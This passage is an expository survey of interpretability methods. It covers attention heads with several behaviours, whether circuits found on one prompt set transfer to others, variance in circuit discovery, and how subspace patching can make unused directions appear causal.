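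In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one likely example of each kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found a head that helps calculate line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

The other head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of its most strongly activating examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, but in each one, as with multiple-choice questions, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it to the output. It also did this when the model was classifying the sentiment of a text or continuing a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general job.

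They compared how the two heads attend. A head's attention is computed by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. The line-width head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, while those of the answer-selection head formed one continuous cloud.

Luger and colleagues treat these clusters as a source of hypotheses rather than as proof. The clusters come from the directions in which the vectors vary most, and those directions may have no effect on attention. A head could also have separate behaviours that show up only in other directions.

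Virtual weights provide a second kind of evidence. The features for "correct answer" and for other kinds of relevant content are almost at right angles in the residual stream, but the answer-selection head's key weights map them to similar vectors, so the head responds to them in nearly the same way. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features with the highest virtual weights to a year feature were all about years.

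Ordinary text may not be enough to settle the question, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a head has to match a multiple-choice query with the correct answer, and a sentiment query with the right sentiment label. The table gives attention scores for a head that does both with one general operation and a head that uses a separate operation for each.

| Query | Key | One operation | Two operations |
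|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Sentiment | Sentiment label | 1 | 1 |
| Multiple choice | Sentiment label | 1 | 0 |
| Sentiment | Correct answer | 1 | 0 |

If the last two combinations never occur, the heads behave identically on every natural input. Luger and colleagues found that the multiple-choice query feature and the sentiment key feature are never active together. A researcher could still create this combination by adding the sentiment feature to an answer in a multiple-choice prompt, then check whether the head attends to that answer.

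A high score in such a test would be good evidence that the head performs one operation, but interference could also produce a high score, because accidental weights can be large between features that never occur together. If the overlap were accidental, though, the head would probably confuse "correct answer" with an arbitrary mixture of features. Luger and colleagues found that the features closest to "correct answer" all marked relevant content, which makes an accident less likely, although they looked at only a handful of examples.

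The best evidence that a head performs one general operation would be a description precise enough to predict what the head does on new kinds of text. Copy suppression comes close to this standard. "Attends to relevant content" is too vague, because almost any example can be made to fit it, and Luger and colleagues say they lack a hypothesis crisp enough to test. The best evidence that a head does separate jobs would be to split it into several smaller heads, each with one behaviour, that together reproduce the original. Removing one of the smaller heads should then leave the other behaviours intact.

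The head may also be the wrong unit for this question. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a function can be spread over several heads while each head takes part in several functions. In that case, a head's individual behaviours may not make sense until a researcher adds up the outputs of all the heads involved.

### Do larger models have more specialised heads?

It isn't clear whether the problem gets worse as models grow. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* argues that it does, because each head in a larger model performs more functions. But a larger model also has more heads to share the work. The examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku don't resolve the question, since Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head partly because its behaviours separated so cleanly.

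*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) offers some evidence in the other direction. It studied heads that seem to help a model work out the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. It selected the heads on one set of sentences, then altered the sentences to see whether the heads still behaved the same way. The heads' behaviour was less robust to these changes in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The paper suggests that the small model's heads may do something simpler that happens to help with ambiguous words, while the larger model's are better candidates for a general role.

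They call this explanation speculative. Ablating a head did about 30 times as much damage in the small model as in the larger one, which could mean that several heads in the larger model share the job. They measured this damage only on the original sentences, so the heads' attention may generalise even if their contribution to the task does not.

### What can a narrow dataset support?

Testing a neuron or attention head on a narrow dataset can show that it matters for inputs of that kind, and sometimes how it works on them. One clear exception in the dataset can also disprove a general claim, such as that a head only copies digits. But these tests can't show what the neuron or head does on other inputs, or what else will change if someone removes it.

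Narrow datasets can also help isolate a mechanism that ordinary text obscures. Luger and colleagues studied another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that often attends between places and people, with no obvious rule. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in one country when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The head's weights were consistent with this, since a country's query vector pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was neutral towards cities elsewhere.

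On ordinary text, the rule explained only some of what the head did. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written Zambian features at that position, so it carried information about a different country, though this wasn't visible from the tokens. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, still far below the original value, so something about Ivory Coast itself, or about this sentence, also matters.

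A label can be wrong for some inputs even within the behaviour it describes. Attention patterns suggested that the line-width head connects the two tokens of any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. None of the examples they had looked at before showed this limit.

Studying ordinary text helps with these problems but can miss rare behaviours. If a head does a second job on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no examples. Averages over a large dataset also hide such a rare behaviour, because it contributes almost nothing to a figure like 76.9%. To find it, a researcher has to suspect that it exists and write prompts that would trigger it.

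## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts hold on others?

A circuit found on one set of prompts often works on prompts with different words, but it can fail when the structure of the prompts changes. A new search on the new prompts often finds a different circuit, even when the model seems to use the same mechanism.

Friedman and colleagues (2024) found that simplified versions of trained models closely matched the originals on familiar kinds of input but not on new ones. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) call such cases interpretability illusions. Some published circuits have a similar problem.

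### A circuit that outperforms its model

The IOI circuit is supposed to discard the repeated name, so it shouldn't be able to select one when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on such sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on 200 such sentences, made by adding a clause like "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". They also wrote a version with a third mention of Mary.

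| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model did worse with each extra mention of Mary, but the circuit stayed accurate. It even favored the right name by a wider margin than the full model did, although the procedure it is thought to follow can't solve these sentences.

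Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the ablation. Only John's name occurs twice in the original sentences, so in the published circuit only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repeats. The ablation replaces the signals on all the missing paths with averages. The isolated circuit therefore receives a signal that "John" is a repeat but none that "Mary" is, which reveals the answer. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the intact model, but in the isolated circuit it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

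The intact model still favoured the right name by odds of about eight to one when "Mary" appeared twice. Two other S-inhibition heads attended mostly to "John" even in the intact model, which may partly explain this. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found the same 26 heads. Handling the second "Mary" took only 10 more connections than the original circuit's 110, and the third took another 10. The enlarged circuits recovered 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference.

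Nainani and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well. That seems fair for the heads, most of which kept their roles, but the original diagram was still wrong about how the model handled these sentences. The enlarged circuits also leave over a fifth of the logit difference unexplained, and we don't fully know how the model chooses between two repeated names. Word order seems to matter, because the model did better when the right name came first, and one previous token head responded mostly to whichever name came first.

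### Failures on ordinary prompts

A circuit can also fail on individual prompts of the kind researchers used to find it, even when its average result is good. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 donors for resampling ablation and measured the KL divergence between the model and the circuit for all one million pairs.

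| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst | Average with matched donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

In the worst IOI pair, Sean gives a basketball to someone. The model predicted "Tiffany", the other person in the sentence, while the circuit predicted "them". The ten worst pairs all involved a kiss, a necklace or a basketball, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. But four of the ten involved the basketball, which isn't romantic. In all ten, the right answer was a woman's name and the donor prompt mentioned only men, so the parts missing from the circuit might carry information about gender instead.

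Seven of the ten worst pairs for Python documentation had the same donor, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" each time, even though the word was not in the prompt. This is good evidence that parts outside the circuit affect the answer. The Greater-Than circuit did better, and its top prediction matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

This test is harsher than the ones researchers used to find the circuits. In the original IOI tests, for example, the donor had the same place and object as the prompt. The last column of the table shows how much the divergence falls with matched donors. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test because the published explanation of IOI doesn't depend on the place or the object. If that explanation were complete, changing them should have little effect, but the average divergence for IOI is almost nine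 times as high with unmatched donors as with matched ones. Even with matched donors, the circuit sometimes confidently repeated the subject or took a name from the donor.

The reported divergence values are less convincing than the predictions. In one of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top prediction was the right name, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence of 13.5.

Random sampling can put an upper limit on how common bad results are, but it may miss the worst one. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 1,049 independent pairs are enough to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. Detecting rarer failures requires a larger sample or a deliberate search.

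### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Most automated methods average each connection's importance over a dataset and return a single circuit. If the model handles some prompts differently from others, that circuit may be a mixture of mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing addition with entity binding, a task where the model has to recall which object is in which box. The table gives faithfulness scores in Llama 3.1 8B for three circuits, each with 5% of the model's connections.

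| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits are almost useless for each other's task, but the third circuit scores well on both. It shares only 28% of its connections with both single-task circuits, 15% with the addition circuit alone, and 55% with the entity-binding circuit alone. A researcher who saw just the high scores could easily mistake this mixture for one mechanism.

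Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, with changes such as three people instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one. For each pair of versions, they tested whether the circuit found on one version was about as faithful on the second as the second version's own circuit, allowing for noise. The table combines results from three models.

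| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. For example, in Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

The seven pairs that transferred neither way are the best evidence for different mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one version may need everything the other needs and more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not the reverse. A transfer can also fail because the circuit lacks a few connections, as the IOI circuit did for the second "Mary".

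To address this, Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. They tried this on the seven pairs that transferred neither way, and specified the number of groups in advance. The groups mostly kept the two versions apart, and in four of the seven pairs the resulting circuits clearly worked on different versions. Random groups showed some separation in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so its groups are best treated as hypotheses to test.

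### Different circuits for the same computation

When a second search returns different connections, the model may still be using the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a task that changes the words but keeps the procedure the same. The model sees five words and a target, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must predict the target.

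Four sets of prompts each used words from a different band of frequency in the training text. A fifth set used words from all four bands in proportion to their natural frequency. Running the search method ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

The circuits looked slightly specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The difference was only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points across the models, but it was too consistent to be chance.

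However, connections found in only one band also improved accuracy on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections that appeared in all five bands, then added the connections unique to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band those connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Dividing the second gain by the first gives a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, at 81%.

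The connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core, which contains only the connections that appeared in all five sets, recovered between 14% and 71%, with the lowest figure in the largest model. The claim that the circuits share a sufficient core is therefore true only if a connection counts as shared when most of the circuits contain it.

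Individual circuits were not fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits had more connections. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that a circuit can describe the right mechanism but lack connections it needs for other words.

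The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism because the replacements worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. The models could have computed that answer in different ways for different bands.

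As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether these methods could detect different mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, while disabling the MLPs in those layers did the opposite.

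In those six models, circuits for one rule were 99.9% accurate on that rule and 58% accurate on the other. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The methods can therefore detect a clean separation between mechanisms, although a partial separation in a model trained on ordinary text might be harder to detect.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found broad transfer on a second task, where the model had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with the subject. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%. Only one model did significantly better on the band used to find the circuit, by 1.9 points. The circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this task.

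These experiments compare connections between whole heads and MLP layers, so they could miss differences in the features those components use. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that a head in the IOI circuit can keep its general role while carrying different signals for different sentence templates. If a head is polysemantic, two circuits can include it for different reasons.

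The choice of evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the strict core's own connections in the largest model, accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy rose to about 97% when they kept every outgoing connection from the core's parts, as in a node evaluation. A researcher who used only the second test would conclude that the strict core was almost sufficient.

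### Why more than one circuit can work

Networks often have several ways to produce the same output. In the IOI circuit, for example, backup heads take over when the name mover heads are missing, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues) found that backup heads contribute more when important heads are missing, and named this the Hydra effect.

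Some alternative routes are active even without damage. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that several paths in Llama 2 7B wrote the answer at the same time as the model reasoned step by step. One path may take the answer from the question and another from the model's earlier reasoning.

When connections are redundant, small differences between datasets can change which ones a search keeps. Suppose connections A and B carry the same information and the network needs only one of them. ACDC removes a connection if that raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold, say 0.001. On one set of prompts, removing A raises the divergence by 0.0009, so ACDC removes A and then has to keep B. On another set, removing A raises it by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A and can remove B. The two circuits differ even though the model works the same way on both sets.

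Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a separate method to rank the connections by importance. Between 59% and 84% of the connections found in only one set fell below the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, while the strict core ranked well above it. The searches also found different connections when the words came from the same band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs on a band, but the circuits worked equally well on one another's prompts.

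These models were only partly redundant. Removing a circuit's connections from the full model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than 0.5% in the rest. If the model had contained a second, completely separate circuit, it could still have done the task. The different circuits are therefore more likely to be overlapping parts of one larger mechanism, in which some connections are essential and others can replace one another.

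Even a complete search might not identify a single correct explanation. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on logical functions and listed every explanation that met the usual criteria. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size.

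This problem is called non-identifiability because the evidence doesn't identify a single explanation. For example, suppose a network detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both procedures always give the same output, so only evidence about the intermediate steps could distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that several explanations can pass even tests of the intermediate steps.

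### Making the search more stable

Some of the variation comes from the search method and can be reduced. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a change to EAP-IG, which multiplies the total change in an activation between the corrupted and original prompts by the average gradient along the way. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step:

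EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP score = Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a is the activation, g is the gradient, and K is the number of steps. Suppose there are two steps. The activation stays at 0 in the first, where the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 2.5, while CEAP gives 1 because the large gradient occurred when the activation wasn't changing.

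Wu and colleagues ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset. The CEAP circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend the simpler remedy of running the search at least three times and keeping the connections found in most runs.

Anani and colleagues go further and offer a mathematical guarantee. They randomly delete examples from the dataset, run the search on those that remain, and repeat this many times. If a connection appears in more than a chosen proportion τ of the runs, they include it in the circuit. If it is absent from more than that proportion, they exclude it, and otherwise they make no decision. With high confidence, the decisions they do make would stay the same after adding, removing or replacing up to r examples, where

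r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

and p is the probability of deleting each example. If p is 0.9 and τ is 0.95, r is 5.

The guarantee is useful but narrow. Covering 50 changes would require p to be at least 0.986, so each search would use less than 1.4% of the examples on average. Rewriting a dataset with a new template changes every example, which is far more than the guarantee covers. The guarantee also concerns only the circuit's stability, not its correctness, so a search method that always made the same mistake would pass.

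In GPT-2 small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. In image classifiers, they were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. Typical improvements were smaller, but the results suggest that the unstable parts of a circuit are often unnecessary.

### Why templates matter more than word frequency

Circuits seem to transfer well across word frequencies but often badly across sentence templates, most likely because a new template can change the computation the model needs. Replacing common words with rare ones in a copying task doesn't change where in the prompt the model has to get the answer from, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first does. Adding a second "Mary" gives the model another repeated name to handle.

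The two main studies agree where their tasks are most similar. Rai and colleagues found that circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of sequence-completion tasks, and Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task is a kind of sequence completion. The latter group also found little transfer when they trained models to use different mechanisms.

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from how the studies measured success. Rai and colleagues measured the share of the logit difference that a circuit recovered, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly measured how often it gave the right answer. Suppose the right answer's logit exceeds the alternative's by 4 in the full model and by 1.08 in the circuit. If the ablated baseline is zero, the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.27, but it still ranks the right answer above the alternative.

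But circuits can differ much more between templates than between frequency bands. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in IOI and Greater-Than, and in a Pythia model. Sparse training, which leaves a model with fewer connections, didn't clearly solve the problem.

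Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be infeasible because people can phrase the task in endless ways. That conclusion would follow if new templates kept requiring new mechanisms, but low overlap alone doesn't show that they do. GPT-2 small handled the extra mentions of Mary with the same heads and a few more connections, so one larger circuit might cover many templates. However, the seven pairs that didn't transfer in either direction suggest that some versions of a task do use different mechanisms.

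Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by searching for a circuit several times on each template, keeping the connections that recur, and testing the resulting circuits on the other templates. When a circuit fails, they could restore a few missing connections at a time. The templates probably share a mechanism if a small addition fixes the failure, but separate mechanisms are more likely if the circuit works only after they add most of the other template's circuit.

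## Can an intervention make an unused direction look like part of the mechanism?

Yes, a researcher can replace the activation along a direction that the intact network doesn't use and still see the output change as predicted. This can happen because the replacement mixes activations from two inputs, and the mixture may activate a route that neither input activates by itself.

The risk is greatest when researchers look for individual features. A layer has a fixed list of heads, but a feature can lie along any direction, so researchers often use an optimiser to search for a direction that has the effect they are looking for.

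### Patching along one direction

Activation patching copies an activation from one input (the source) into the run on another (the base), as resampling ablation does. In subspace activation patching, researchers copy only the part that lies along one or more chosen directions. For a single direction with unit vector v, the formula is

patched = base + (v · source − v · base) v

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first equals the input, which is 1 or −1, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is always 0 and is the network's output. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (−1, 0). If v is (1, 1)/√2, their dot products with v differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to the base.

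| What is patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction v | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |

Patching along v changes the output from 0 to 1, although the network always outputs 0 without the patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The first coordinate is causally disconnected, meaning that changing it can't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies between ordinary inputs. Inputs differ along v because of the first coordinate, and patching along v affects the output through the second.

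The last row suggests a simple check. If v really carried the feature, copying the whole layer should normally have an effect too.

### Two cases in language models

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 (counting from zero) lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task.

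The researchers looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the intended output when patched. They ran DAS on the MLP's neurons and on the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both directions on new names and a new template. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference means that, on average, the model no longer favours either name.

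| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on the rest of the model. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its component in those dimensions, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model give the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks. The stream is also a safer place to search because the signal from earlier parts of the model can't bypass it.

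The second case is factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) trained a direction for each of 40 pairs of facts. Patching along it could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP layer did almost nothing.

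These patches are closely related to rank-one fact editing, which changes a fact by adding a small correction to the matrix W that an MLP layer uses to write to the residual stream. The correction is the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + abᵀ

On a given base prompt, a patch adds a fixed vector to the layer's output. An edit adds the same vector if a equals that vector and b has a dot product of 1 with the base activation, so every such patch has a matching edit. The edit applies to all tokens rather than just one, but Makelov and colleagues found that the model's predictions hardly differed between the two.

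An edit can activate a dormant route, which may explain why Hase and colleagues (2023) could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. This is acceptable for editing, since the aim is to change the model, but a successful edit shouldn't be treated as evidence that the layer stored the fact.

### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion wherever an MLP lies between two parts that communicate through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no role in the task. They argue that such an MLP will usually contain both ingredients:

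- A dormant direction, because some pattern of neuron activations can write to almost any direction in the stream, including the one that carries the signal.
- A disconnected direction that tracks the signal, because the neurons read the stream and there are many more of them than it has dimensions. Much of what they pick up stays in dimensions that have no effect on the output.

Neither ingredient requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. To test this, the researchers trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was larger than with the real MLP. This result is their best evidence that the direction's success depends on where the layer is, and it would be hard to explain if the direction were part of a learned mechanism. However, they found the illusion in only two settings, so how common it is remains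 a prediction.

### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) think "illusion" is the wrong word. They treat a direction as a genuine representation of a variable if swapping activations along it changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues also require the direction to carry the information when nobody intervenes. The two groups therefore mean different things by a model "using" a direction.

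Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject a good direction. Their example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The network therefore outputs x, and the third unit seems to carry it. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. If the source input is 5 and the base input is 1, patching the third unit gives an output of 5, but patching with only (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8.

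The remaining part in this calculation is shorter than unit length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to unit length in their experiments, and if we do the same here, the patch gives 5. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example rescaling removes the objection.

However, the test can't separate the good direction from a bad one in this network. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected first unit with the dormant second one, so the test should reject it. But after rescaling, it also gives 5, and without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the good direction. The IOI result is therefore stronger when combined with the random-weight experiment and the whole-layer patch.

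The example also shows why it is difficult to define the true mechanism. Measured along rotated axes, the same network computes

x − x + x

In this description, the supposedly misleading direction carries the first x, and another direction normally cancels it. Patching only the first direction gives x′ − x + x, which is x′. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this network, but they think it is meaningful in a transformer because heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, and a similar redescription would have to mix their activations. The layer 8 MLP could still contain two useful signals that cancel, but it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating parts did.

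Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from language models. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. This warning is fair, but on IOI a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6:1, which is a substantial change even if the prediction rarely flips.

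Their objection to the factual recall experiment is more convincing. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer. Success at that tells us little about how the model recalls facts in general. Training on many facts and testing on new ones would be a better experiment. The conference version, which Geiger also coauthored, says the illusion seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

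The two groups agree on more than their dispute over terminology suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching flipped about 70% of predictions in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. A successful patch is enough to show that a direction can control the output. But a circuit explanation describes what the model does on ordinary inputs, so it has to meet the stricter standard.

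*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an informal forum post from 2026, considers a model that receives two inputs that are always equal, where only the first affects the output. The post argues that an explanation naming the second as the cause can still pass the formal test for a causal abstraction. Testing the model on inputs that differ from each other would expose the mistake.

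### Unnatural activations and hidden pathways

Checking whether the patched activation could occur naturally can reject a valid patch as well as a misleading one. In the two-coordinate example, no input produces (0, 1). Patching the third unit of the small network gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but that patch works through the correct pathway.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often produce activations outside the natural range. They call this divergence harmless if the later computation ignores it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In (1, 0, 5), only the first unit doesn't match the source, and no later computation uses that unit. Grant and colleagues add that whether a change is harmless can depend on the claim being made.

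*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests ways to tell whether a successful intervention works through a pathway the model normally uses or through an unused one. The researchers planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions relied on them.

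Distance from natural activations was a poor way to identify successful interventions that relied on planted pathways. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The interventions that relied on planted pathways tended to produce activations closer to the natural ones.

Liu and Chen's alternative restricts later neurons to their range on ordinary inputs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better in some of these cases, but no method was reliable in all of them.

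Optimised searches were especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when these pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS successes depended mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed this kind of dependence. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject-verb agreement showed it in a search that excluded the direction thought to carry the real signal.

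The low rates are reassuring for ordinary patches in the residual stream, where Liu and Chen intervened. These results are not a test of the prediction about MLP layers, and the check can miss pathways that keep every neuron in its normal range.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

Averaging can also make an intervention look successful when it often fails. Suppose an intervention meant to raise the logit difference raises it by 3 on 60% of prompts but lowers it by 1 on the other 40%. The average effect is still a rise of 1.4.

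*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, gives two examples. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for IOI as a whole, but its activations suggested that it mattered only when the repeated name came first. In the second, researchers added steering vectors to a model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction. The average effect grew smoothly with the strength of the vector, but on a significant fraction of inputs the answers moved the other way.

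Plotting the effect on each prompt or reporting results separately for each template would expose both problems. The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the average. It also warns against removing prompts until the variance looks small, because the researcher could then choose the data that fit the hypothesis.

### The wrong operation behind a good score

Sometimes an intervention has a real and fairly consistent effect, but researchers mislabel it. An informal 2026 forum post describes this problem for function vectors, which researchers extract from a model while it follows examples of a task. Adding such a vector to a prompt without examples should make the model do the same task.

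The task was to move a month forward by k, so that March becomes June when k is 3. The researchers extracted vectors from Llama-3.2-3B using examples that covered all 12 months or only some of them. The vectors passed the usual checks. The model could do the task from the examples, vectors extracted from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, and adding even the worst set of vectors raised average accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26.

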